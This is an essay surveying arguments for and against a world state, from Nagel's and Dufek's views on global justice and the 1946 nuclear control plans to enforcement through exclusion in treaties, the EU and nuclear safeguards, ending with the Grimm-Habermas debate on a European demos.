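The American philosopher Thomas Nagel supplied the best-known premise of the argument from justice, though he did not call for a world state. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that full justice is impossible without a sovereign. He meant egalitarian justice, under which people should not have less than others for reasons they cannot control, such as their parents' wealth. He thought that everyone has humanitarian duties to everyone else, such as saving strangers from starvation, but that these duties end once basic needs are met.

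Nagel took part of his argument from Hobbes. A fair system of property, taxes and schools depends on millions of people acting consistently, so someone who wants to be just cannot achieve it alone. She needs assurance that others will comply, and Nagel thought only a sovereign could give it. He also argued that citizens share a special responsibility, because their state forces them to obey and claims to act in their name. They are both subjects of the law and, in a sense, its authors, so each can ask why the law leaves her worse off than others. A Swede can ask this of her government, but she shares no government with a garment worker in Bangladesh, so on Nagel's view the gap between their wages is not unjust, however large it is.

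Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, fills in a step that Nagel left implicit. Thousands of shoppers may widen the wage gap by buying the cheapest shirts, although none of them does anything wrong. If an inequality is unjust only when somebody is responsible for it, this gap is unjust only if the shoppers belong to a group that can decide and act as one. Such a group needs a central procedure for making and enforcing decisions. Miklosi nevertheless rejects Nagel's conclusion, arguing that even on Nagel's account, the standards of justice should apply to the system of states as a whole.

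Nagel's argument does not create a duty to build a world state. Lowry (2008) points out in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* that Nagel also thought citizens need not extend their shared institutions beyond their borders. But he predicted that global justice might come about after strong states had created "patently unjust and illegitimate global structures of power" that suited their interests. Only then would people have institutions worth taking over and making democratic.

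In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?", 2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied that global bodies already make rules for people who cannot avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes their remark about the World Trade Organization that "opting out is not a real option", because a country outside it would lose access to world markets. The organisation's rules required India, for example, to start granting full patents on medicines in 2005. Patients who could no longer buy a cheap copy of a new drug might complain to the Indian government, but it had little choice. Cohen and Sabel thought some duties lie between charity and equality, such as a duty to take everyone's interests into account when making rules for them. They did not conclude that Indians and Americans owe one another equal shares.

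Lowry adds that coercion can come "from the side" as well as from above. A rich country can enforce unequal terms because its poorer partner knows how much damage it could do. The WTO's history shows that its rules bind powerful countries differently from weaker ones. The United States kept its access to world markets even after it blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal court, which left the court unable to hear cases from December 2019.

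Cohen and Sabel are right that Nagel distinguished too sharply between fellow citizens and everyone else. Their reply also weakens one case for a world state. If people can treat one another unjustly without a common sovereign, they do not need a sovereign for justice to apply to them, though they may still need one to achieve justice.

### Dufek's dilemma for cosmopolitans

Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, argues that they do. He is criticising philosophers such as Brian Barry and Simon Caney, who want a great deal of global justice but say that they do not want a world state. His argument has roughly five steps:

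1. Strong cosmopolitans want more than relief from poverty and atrocities. They want equal opportunities worldwide, limits on global inequality, or the full list of rights in the UN's human rights covenants.
2. Communities that govern themselves will make choices that conflict with these standards.
3. Some governments and companies, including very powerful ones, will resist correction.
4. Only an authority with the final say, and more force than those who resist, can reliably correct them.
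5. An authority of that kind over everyone on earth is a world state.

Dufek borrows an example from the philosopher Avery Kolers to show how communities would diverge. A libertarian community makes private property an absolute right, while its communist neighbours abolish private property. Neither meets the cosmopolitan's standard of equality, and the gap in wealth between them grows. A cosmopolitan must either respect their decisions and give up the standard, or give some higher body final authority to enforce it.

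Barry hoped to avoid a world state. He wanted rich people everywhere to pay taxes for the benefit of poor people everywhere, but thought states could collect the money and that self-interest would help keep them in the scheme. He also wanted tight outside control over how governments spent the money. If a country's rulers stole it, outsiders could remove them and place the country under international trusteeship. Dufek doubts that anyone could run this scheme without a world bureaucracy and a political authority above it.

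A much more modest scheme has already met the resistance he expects. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. In 2025, after members of the US Congress threatened a retaliatory tax, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the main provisions.

The European Union is the best counterexample, since for decades it has moved money from richer members to poorer ones without an army or a police force that could make the richer ones pay. It has also withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of judges. But its regular budget is only about one per cent of its members' income, and every member has to agree to the long-term spending plan. Dufek notes that the EU has no common tax system, and he expects that one would need strong political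 backing at the centre. Europe shows that states can share some wealth voluntarily, but not that they would share enough to satisfy an egalitarian.

Caney tries to avoid the need for a world state by separating the elements of sovereignty. He thinks a global institution could have legal authority without being supreme, or without having the final say on everything. But Caney also wants global institutions to levy fines and punish wrongdoers, so Dufek thinks Scheuerman's objection to Pogge's disarmament plan applies here too. The objection has less force for cosmopolitans who would settle for gradual and partial progress, because they can reject Dufek's fourth step, which is about correcting violations reliably.

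Dufek shows at most that a world state is necessary for these aims, and South Africa is a reminder that it might not be sufficient. Since apartheid ended in 1994, South Africans have had a democratic government, national taxes and a constitution that promises access to housing and health care. Yet South Africa is still one of the most unequal countries on record, with incomes about as unequal as those across the whole world.

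Dufek would rather lower the aims than build the state. He shares Kant's fear of despotism and would enforce only a core of basic rights. He cites Walzer, who asks whether a foreign legion of "Teachers with Swords" should make schools that exclude girls admit them. Something like this happened in Afghanistan, where millions of girls went to school while foreign troops were there. After the troops left in 2021, the Taliban closed secondary schools to girls. A strong cosmopolitan can reply that this is why rights need permanent force behind them, though Dufek would take it to show how much force even one right requires.

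### Rights and votes above the state

The American political theorist Luis Cabrera accepts the conclusion that Barry and Caney try to avoid. In *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), he argued that a system of sovereign states is biased by design. Governments answer to their own voters, so even decent ones give little weight to outsiders. He proposed integrating states step by step under democratic institutions, somewhat as Europe has done, until everyone could claim rights through bodies above their own government.

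In *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), Cabrera drew on interviews with Dalit activists in India. The caste system treats Dalits as untouchable. India's constitution bans untouchability, but the activists found that officials often failed to protect them, so they took their complaints to the United Nations. The Indian government worked to keep caste off the agenda of the UN's 2001 conference on racism, arguing that it was an internal matter. UN committees could criticise India but not give it orders. Cabrera thinks that a government that refuses even to hear such a challenge shows a kind of arrogance, and that people should be able to take it to an institution above the state.

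This is a strong case for an outside court but a weaker one for a world state, because the European Court of Human Rights already hears complaints of this kind by treaty. Cabrera can answer that the people who most need such a court are often those whose government will not accept one. But if India would not accept a court, it would hardly accept a world parliament, so his gradual route depends on governments changing their minds first. His world state would keep national governments for most purposes, so it would be more like a federation than a centralised country.

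The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Global democracy* that humanity can deal with war, global injustice and environmental damage only at the global level, if at all. In his 2008 book of the same name, he proposed adding a popularly elected assembly to the United Nations and letting it gradually take power. He insisted that the world government must be sovereign, since voters would not be deciding anything if states could ignore the assembly.

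Tännsjö later lost faith in this peaceful route, partly because he came to accept that no state had ever formed without violence. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) still wants a world government that answers to an elected assembly, but he now thinks that a despotic one might have to come first. He puts most weight on global heating. Unlike a nuclear war, it has a timetable, so there will be a last moment when people can still act. He thinks that national democracies could continue under a global despot, though without sovereignty, and that global democracy would remain the long-term goal.

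Governments did protect the ozone layer without a despot. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, they have phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying it. That was easier than stopping global heating, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell, whereas giving up coal, oil and gas affects the whole economy. Tännsjö may therefore be right that voluntary cooperation will be too slow. But his proposal also depends on a power that could take over the world in time and would then cut emissions, and the two countries with the best chance of taking over, the United States and China, are the two largest emitters.

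### One world or none

In August 1945 American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and within months many scientists, including several who had helped build the bomb, were calling for a world government. They reasoned that the physics was no secret, so other countries would have bombs within a few years. No defence could stop every bomber, and one bomber could now destroy a city. A government that feared an attack would be tempted to strike first. A treaty that merely banned the bomb would not remove the temptation, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, and no government could be sure what the others were hiding. In 1946 a group of scientists published a bestselling essay collection, *One World or None*.

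Albert Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government together and entrust the atomic bomb to it. He would have given it only two powers: authority over all military matters, and the right to intervene where a minority oppressed the majority and so created a risk of war. He said he feared that such a government might become a tyranny, but feared another war more.

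American officials adopted part of the scientists' reasoning. In March 1946 Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, published a report written largely by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel rejected a system based on inspection alone. Inspectors of nationally run uranium plants would have to prove that someone was secretly diverting the output. If only an international agency could run such plants, finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation, and other countries would have time to react.

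Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. His plan had four main terms:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with the mining of uranium, and would license and inspect the rest.
- Countries that broke the rules would face certain and swift punishment.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
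- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto in the United Nations, where America's friends had a majority. Baruch's plan put controls first, which would have left the United States with the only bombs in the world while foreign inspectors learned where Soviet industry was. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Moscow's agreement. Milder terms might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

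The wider movement outlasted the plan. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. The movement lost most of its support after the Korean War began in 1950.

The nuclear powers came to rely on deterrence, under which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back. In 1968 states agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It left uranium plants in national hands and relied on inspectors, which was roughly the arrangement Oppenheimer's panel had thought inadequate. It has worked better than the panel feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

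"One world or none" was wrong if it was a forecast for the following few decades, but it is much harder to refute as a claim about the long run. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been one per cent each year. The world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since Hiroshima, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that the risk is lower. At the same rate, the world would have less than a one per cent chance of avoiding one for five centuries. The nuclear powers could reduce the yearly risk without a world state, and they have cut the number of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. A world state would have its own risks, including a civil war in which rebels seized nuclear weapons. The argument from survival succeeds only if those risks are smaller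 than the lowest risk that states can achieve by treaty.

### Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable

Unlike writers who propose a world state, the American political scientist Alexander Wendt predicts one. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and argues that world politics will eventually produce one.

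He combines the danger of modern weapons with the German philosopher Hegel's idea that people want not only safety but also recognition from others as persons whose will counts. Groups want this recognition too. Those denied it tend to fight for it, as slaves and colonised peoples did, so an order that denies it to some of its members is unstable. Meanwhile, states without a common authority keep developing more destructive weapons, until the strong can no longer safely ignore the weak. North Korea is a poor country of about 26 million people, but an American president met its leader three times in 2018 and 2019, largely because it had nuclear weapons.

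Wendt thinks these pressures push the world through five stages.

| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | They recognise no rights in one another | Any state may be conquered |
| Society of states | They recognise one another's sovereignty | They may still go to war, and individuals have no standing across borders |
| World society | They recognise foreign individuals too, and settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the peace |
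| Collective security | They defend one another against attack | Each state can still withdraw its help |
| World state | A common authority binds them to do so | Wendt thinks it does |

This is a teleological explanation, which explains a process partly by the end it tends towards. A marble dropped into a bowl will settle at the bottom, whichever path it takes. Wendt compares world politics to such systems, which reach the same stable end-state from many starting points.

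The main objection is that people can see where they are heading and turn back. In Shannon and Wendt (2005), *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon used Wendt's own earlier work to make this objection. Wendt had become famous in the 1990s for arguing that the lack of a world government does not by itself make states enemies, because they can learn to treat one another as rivals or friends. If states have that much choice, they can also choose not to form a world state. Wendt had already accepted that human choices matter throughout the process, but he thought the demand for recognition would increasingly limit them.

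That answer does not show that a world state is inevitable. Wendt would have to show that every other arrangement is unstable, but deterrence between nuclear powers has lasted for more than seventy years. The weapons that are supposed to drive states together might destroy them first. So far, the struggle for recognition has mostly produced more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonised peoples wanted governments of their own. Wendt could reply that these new states will still want protection they cannot get alone. But his prediction has no date, so no delay would count against it. Wendt (2015) was still defending it in a lecture twelve years later, and Dufek remarks that it seems to concern "a truly long run", which makes it of little use to anyone deciding what to do now.

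### How much of a state it would have to be

These writers disagree about what a world state would do, so opponents of one version might accept another. Dufek is thinking of the most demanding version, in which everyone on earth is a citizen and world law overrides national law. Such a state would need something like the tax office, courts and police of an existing country. Cabrera's federation would be nearly as ambitious about rights, but would leave much of the work to national governments. Tännsjö's world government could leave national institutions in place, as long as it could overrule them.

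Wendt asks for much less. In his world state, nations could keep their own armies, cultures and domestic politics, as long as a common authority could command a joint response to aggression. It would not need a single leader or a central cabinet. Habermas's world organisation is similar, except that its members could withhold their troops.

Baruch's Authority would have been even more limited, with the final say over one industry and no army of its own. Countries that wanted to punish a violator would have had to use their own forces, so by the strict definition it would not have been a world state. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn tried to solve this problem by proposing to abolish all national armed forces except lightly armed police and give the United Nations a standing force of several hundred thousand. The UN could make laws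 to keep the world disarmed, but it would have no general power over trade, schools or civil rights.

Walzer might find Clark and Sohn's limited world government easier to accept than a global state that redistributed wealth and enforced uniform rights, since it would leave each people free to run its own affairs. Cabrera would see little value in it, because it could not help a Dalit whom the local police refused to protect. Even its short list of tasks would require a great deal of power. To keep every country disarmed, inspectors would need access to any factory or laboratory on earth, and the world force would have to be able to defeat any government that tried to stop them.

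## Can law bind states without a world police?

Clark and Sohn wanted the United Nations to have an army because they did not expect states to stay disarmed on trust. Most arguments for a world state make a similar assumption, which goes back to Hobbes's claim that rules bind nobody unless a common power enforces them. If he was right, the society of states and Habermas's three levels are only bargains that last until someone powerful wants to break them. Whether he was right is partly a factual question, because several treaties and unions have tried to enforce common rules without a strong central army, some with much more success than others.

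### Exclusion as a form of enforcement

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that people who deny that international law is really law wrongly assume there is only one way to enforce rules. A modern state relies on its own officials to enforce its law, and they can use force. But a legal system can also leave enforcement to others, who can deny the lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting.

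One of their historical examples is medieval Iceland. From 930 Icelanders had a national assembly, a code of law and several levels of courts, but no king, army or police. The only important national officer was the Lawspeaker, who recited a third of the laws from memory each year. Victims had to bring their own cases. Someone who lost a minor case owed a fine of three marks. If he did not pay, he faced banishment for three years, and if he stayed in the country anyway, he became a full outlaw. Anyone could then kill him without penalty, and anyone who sheltered him risked outlawry too. Few people could manage for long without their neighbours in a harsh country with little food to spare.

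This was rougher than the word "exclusion" suggests, since the last resort was a licence to kill. Still, the violence came from private people rather than a central authority, and the system lasted for more than three centuries. Antonsson, in *History*, describes how it ended. The holders of chieftaincies chose the judges, and a few families gathered up these chieftaincies until, by the late 1250s, three men held them all. All three were beholden to the king of Norway. The Icelanders accepted the king's rule in 1262–64, and royal power took over prosecuting cases and carrying out sentences. Historians disagree about why power became so concentrated, but after it did, an ordinary farmer could hardly hope to outlaw one of the three men.

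The legal scholar Joshua Kleinfeld replied to Hathaway and Shapiro in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* (2011) that exclusion enforces a law only if the law itself authorises it. When the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, fear of public scorn may have helped make him obey, but no legal rule called for that scorn, so it was not enforcement. When a country wins a case at the World Trade Organization and then raises tariffs on the loser, the tariffs can count as enforcement because the organisation has permitted them. Kleinfeld also pointed out that Hathaway and Shapiro had described a mechanism without showing that it works.

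### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions to enforce its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Nobody can shut a country out of the benefits of a healthy ozone layer, so the treaty's designers added a benefit that members could withhold. Members may trade the controlled chemicals only with one another, and they can suspend the trading rights of a member that breaks the limits. This gave countries that exported refrigerators and cars a strong reason to join. Richer members also pay into a fund that helps developing countries switch to substitutes.

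The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. The treaty banned its production worldwide from 2010, but emissions began to rise after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and by 2019 had traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of it to the area around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*.

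The emissions then fell quickly. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level before 2013. Worldwide, the drop from 2018 to 2019 was about as large as the earlier rise, according to NOAA (2021), the American government's atmospheric research agency. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30 points.

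The other members never suspended China's trading rights. A campaign group found factories that admitted using the gas, and the Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. The threat of a penalty may have made the government more anxious to act, but we can't tell from this case by how much. Embarrassment in front of the other members is not legal enforcement by Kleinfeld's test, and China used its own force to close the factories.

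Detection also had gaps. Scientists could not trace all of the excess gas to eastern China, and the University of Bristol reports that the treaty's members responded by planning more measuring stations. The breach went on for about six years before it became public, but it did limited harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades and the emissions stopped soon afterwards.

### Fining Hungary

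In December 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by making it almost impossible to apply for asylum and by pushing migrants back across the Serbian border without a hearing. Hungary did not comply. In June 2024 the court ordered it to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million for each further day of delay. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán called the decision outrageous, and his government let the payment deadlines pass.

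The European Commission pays out the EU's funds, so it collected Hungary's fine by subtracting it from money the country was due to receive. It had already done this to Poland, which ran up 68.5 million euros in fines over a coal mine. In 2024 an EU court rejected Poland's complaint about the deductions. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that no violence is necessary in such cases because, when a benefit depends entirely on the people who provide it, those people can withhold it. An order that forbids an unsafe tanker to leave port is harder to enforce this way, because the captain may try to sail anyway.

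The Commission got the money, but a year after the judgment Hungary still had not complied, and its fines had passed 500 million euros. Over a year, the daily fines come to less than 0.2 per cent of Hungary's national income, which a government may think worth paying for a policy that its voters like. The court could set a higher fine, but the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. The other governments can suspend a member's vote only after they have all agreed that it is seriously and persistently violating the EU's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to veto any such finding against each other.

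Larger members have been harder to discipline. In 2003 France and Germany broke the EU's limit on government deficits, and EU finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines.

The EU relies on force within its member states, whose police and courts apply much of its law to people and companies every day. It has no central force to compel member governments, yet its common law has worked for decades, although a determined government can resist a particular rule for years.

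### The American union before 1861

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that states do not have to choose between anarchy and a common ruler. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he calls the structure of the United States between 1787 and 1861 a "negarchy", in which institutions restrained both the member states and the central government to protect people from despotism at home and war with their neighbours. He argues that the union was not a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, and that its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of states.

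Under the first constitution of the United States, Congress could only ask the states for money, and they often failed to send it. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that courts could enforce laws against individuals, but that Congress could enforce a law against a state only by going to war. The new constitution therefore let the federal government tax and prosecute individuals directly. Its customs officers collected most of its income, so it no longer depended on state governments for money.

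The union managed with very little force of its own. Even in 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them in the West, in a country of 31 million people. The states had their own militias. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington called up about 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the rebels dispersed. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. President Jackson threatened to use force, no other state joined in, and South Carolina gave way after Congress agreed to lower the tariffs.

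Georgia got away with more. In the same year, the Supreme Court ruled that the state had no right to imprison two missionaries living on Cherokee land. Georgia kept them in prison for another ten months, and Jackson did not force it to release them.

The arrangement broke down over slavery. Seven states left the union between Abraham Lincoln's election in November 1860 and his inauguration. The threat of exclusion could not hold them, because they wanted to leave. When fighting began and Lincoln asked the remaining states for 75,000 militiamen, four more left. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and the North won it by raising an army far larger than the union's founders had thought safe.

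Hobbes's followers can reasonably cite this as the fate of a union without a strong centre. But it is hard to know what one would have done. In 1854 federal troops helped march Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia, through Boston to the ship that took him back. A larger federal army in the 1850s might have kept the union together by enforcing slavery more thoroughly. A strong central army also does not always prevent civil war. In Spain in 1936, the army's own generals started one. It is safer to conclude that mutual restraint and borrowed militias could settle disputes over taxes, but not a dispute in which a large group of members would rather leave the union than accept defeat.

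### Nuclear safeguards

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the others promise to help them use nuclear energy peacefully. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare each country's records with the nuclear material they find, and use cameras and seals to track it between visits. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice.

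At first the inspectors checked little beyond the sites governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, took advantage of this in the 1980s to run a secret uranium-enrichment programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 countries have accepted it.

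North Korea's breach was visible much earlier. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. It froze its reactor under a deal with the United States in 1994, but the deal collapsed, and in December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which by 2017 banned most North Korean exports, including coal, iron and textiles. North Korea has nevertheless carried out six nuclear tests.

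North Korea traded so little with the rest of the world that other countries had little trade to cut off. Hathaway and Shapiro found the same problem with Burma under military rule. North Korea's main trading partner was China, which did not want its neighbour to collapse. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea.

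In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States, which had troops in the country and was helping to finance its nuclear power stations, threatened to reduce its support. The pressure came from an ally, however, not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Iran up to 2026

For a time, exclusion seemed to work on Iran. After years of sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and to accept close inspection. In return, other countries lifted many of their sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

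Those sanctions did not enforce the agreement under Kleinfeld's test, because nothing in it authorised them against a country that was keeping its terms. They also damaged exclusion as a means of enforcement, because exclusion gives a government a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to end the exclusion.

In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the bombing, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended inspections at the bombed sites. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held any nuclear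 material.

The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but inspectors have been unable to make them since the bombing, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has warned that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it decided to. Inspectors have seen only one site since the bombing, the power station at Bushehr.

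Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 agreement to bring back UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China disputed their right to do so. The sanctions did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and Iran refuses to discuss inspections while under threat. Its ambassador told the IAEA board in November that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Some Iranian members of parliament want to leave the Non-Proliferation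 Treaty and submitted a bill to do so in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

The attack showed that bombing can wreck an enrichment plant and still leave the uranium unaccounted for. It did not test a world police, because two states bombed a third without the Security Council's permission. To account for the uranium, a world police would have to put inspectors on the ground and keep them there. The closest precedent is Iraq after 1991, where the Security Council made a defeated government admit inspectors. Backed by sanctions and the threat of air strikes, they supervised the destruction of most of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons and long-range missiles over seven years.

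### When exclusion is enough

Exclusion works best when membership brings large benefits that the other members control. Hathaway and Shapiro add that a lawbreaker loses more when more countries take part, so a treaty may need a certain number of members before its penalties matter. Members can sometimes create such a benefit, as they did with trade in the ozone treaty. They can do little about a government that prefers isolation or no longer believes it will get the benefits back.

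Breaches also have to be detectable. Air carried CFC-11 from Chinese factories to measuring stations in other countries, so the emissions could be detected without access to the factories. Uranium enrichment leaves far fewer traces at a distance, so inspectors have to get inside the plants, and a government with something to hide can refuse to let them in.

Exclusion also takes time. Sanctions may take years to hurt a government enough to change its mind, and a year of fines did not change the Hungarian government's mind. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after that no penalty could undo what it had learned. Where a single breach can do lasting damage, other states need to detect it early enough for a slow penalty to work.

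The hardest members to design around are those too strong to exclude. The World Trade Organization found that the United States had illegally restricted online gambling sites based in Antigua, and allowed Antigua to retaliate by ignoring up to $21 million worth of American intellectual property rights a year. Antigua, which bought more than half of its imports from the United States and relied on it for security, had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote about the case. If every other member had to join in the retaliation, the United States would have more to lose, but so would each of them, and they might well decide to overlook the offence.

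Some common rules have bound states for decades without a central enforcer, so Hobbes's general claim is false. It is much harder to dismiss a narrower version of his claim, that exclusion fails when a breach is hidden, quick and irreversible, or when the offender is one of the strongest members.

People break the law even in countries with police, so broken treaties alone don't show that the world needs a central enforcer. American police have solved only half to two-thirds of murders in recent years. Stronger evidence would be a rule that states kept breaking, causing serious harm, even though they valued their membership, other members noticed the violations in time, and no offender was too strong to exclude. Hungary comes closest, but its government never had to choose between its asylum policy and EU membership.

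Defenders of a world state could also argue that for some dangers no treaty could meet these conditions. Nuclear weapons may be one such danger. But they would still have to show that a central enforcer would find secret work sooner than a treaty would, and could restrain the strongest states without starting the war it was supposed to prevent. There is almost no evidence on this. The inspections in Iraq show what force can do to a weak country that has just lost a war, and nobody has tried anything similar on a nuclear power.

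## Does legitimate global authority need a global people?

A body that could enforce its rules might still have no right to make them. Miller doubts that people on different continents know and trust one another enough to accept being outvoted. Others think people develop this trust by living under common institutions. Much of the evidence comes from the European Union, and the best-known argument about it is a 1995 exchange between Habermas and Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's constitutional court.

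### Grimm's case against a European constitution

Many politicians in the 1990s thought the EU could become more democratic by adopting a constitution and giving its parliament more power. Grimm thought this would probably make it less democratic.

Hwang, in *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie*, traces Grimm's argument to his idea of a constitution as an act by which a people gives itself the power to govern itself. The EU's treaties are agreements between governments. Turning them into a constitution would require a European people, which Grimm did not think existed. He meant people who feel that they belong together, whether or not they share ancestry, and who argue about the same questions through parties, associations and news media that reach all of them. He considered language the main obstacle. Switzerland manages with several languages, but it is small, and the EU at the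 time had eleven official languages and 370 million people. Portuguese and Finnish farmers might be equally angry about a subsidy cut, but they could not follow the debate in each other's newspapers.

His doubts about a stronger European Parliament follow from this. National ministers help make EU laws, and voters can hold them to account at home, where there is a public debate. Moving any power from the ministers to the Parliament would weaken that control. The Parliament could not make up for the loss, because there was no European public for its members to answer to. Weiler (1995), in *The State "über alles"*, calls this view the "no demos" thesis, after the Greek word for a people as a body of citizens.

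In later essays Grimm also criticized the EU's highest court. The treaties contain many detailed rules that a country would put in ordinary laws, so when the court interprets one of them, no parliament can overrule it. In 2007, for example, the court found that Swedish unions had violated the freedom to provide services when they blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign a Swedish wage agreement. If that freedom had been part of an ordinary Swedish law, Sweden's parliament could have changed it the next year, but changing a treaty requires every member state to agree.

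### Habermas's reply

Habermas agreed that democracy needs a public debate and that Europe had very little of one, but he disagreed about what has to come first. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, he argued that nations and democracies had formed each other. Newspapers, elections, military service and national histories turned villagers who had felt loyal to a valley or a prince into French or German citizens, and those citizens then supported the institutions that had helped to form them. Solidarity between millions of strangers was artificial from the start, so he saw no reason it had to stop at national borders.

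He expected a constitution to speed this up. A referendum would make people across Europe argue about the same text at the same time, and once the Parliament had visible power, parties, unions and campaigners would organise across borders to influence it. Europeans would not need a common newspaper if each country's media reported the controversies in the others, so that people everywhere responded to the same arguments in translation. He thought this already happened for a few days around each summit.

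In *Democracy in Europe*, Habermas (2014) described a union without a single people. Its sovereign would be "doubled" because everyone would take part both as a European citizen and as a member of a national people. Laws would need approval from both the European Parliament and the national governments. This partly answers Grimm's worry, since voters would keep some control through their own ministers, but people might still pay no attention to the Parliament.

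Both men could accept that a people may grow over time. They disagree about whether institutions should have real power over people who do not yet feel that they belong together.

### Thirty years of European evidence

European governments tried a version of what Habermas wanted. In 2004 they signed a constitutional treaty, but they left each country to decide separately whether to ratify it instead of holding one European referendum. The next year, 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it. The governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which they did not call a constitution, and only Ireland held a referendum on that treaty.

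Several treaties from 1993 gave the European Parliament more power, so on Habermas's account voters should have taken more interest in it. Turnout in its elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014, partly because countries with low turnout had joined. It recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024.

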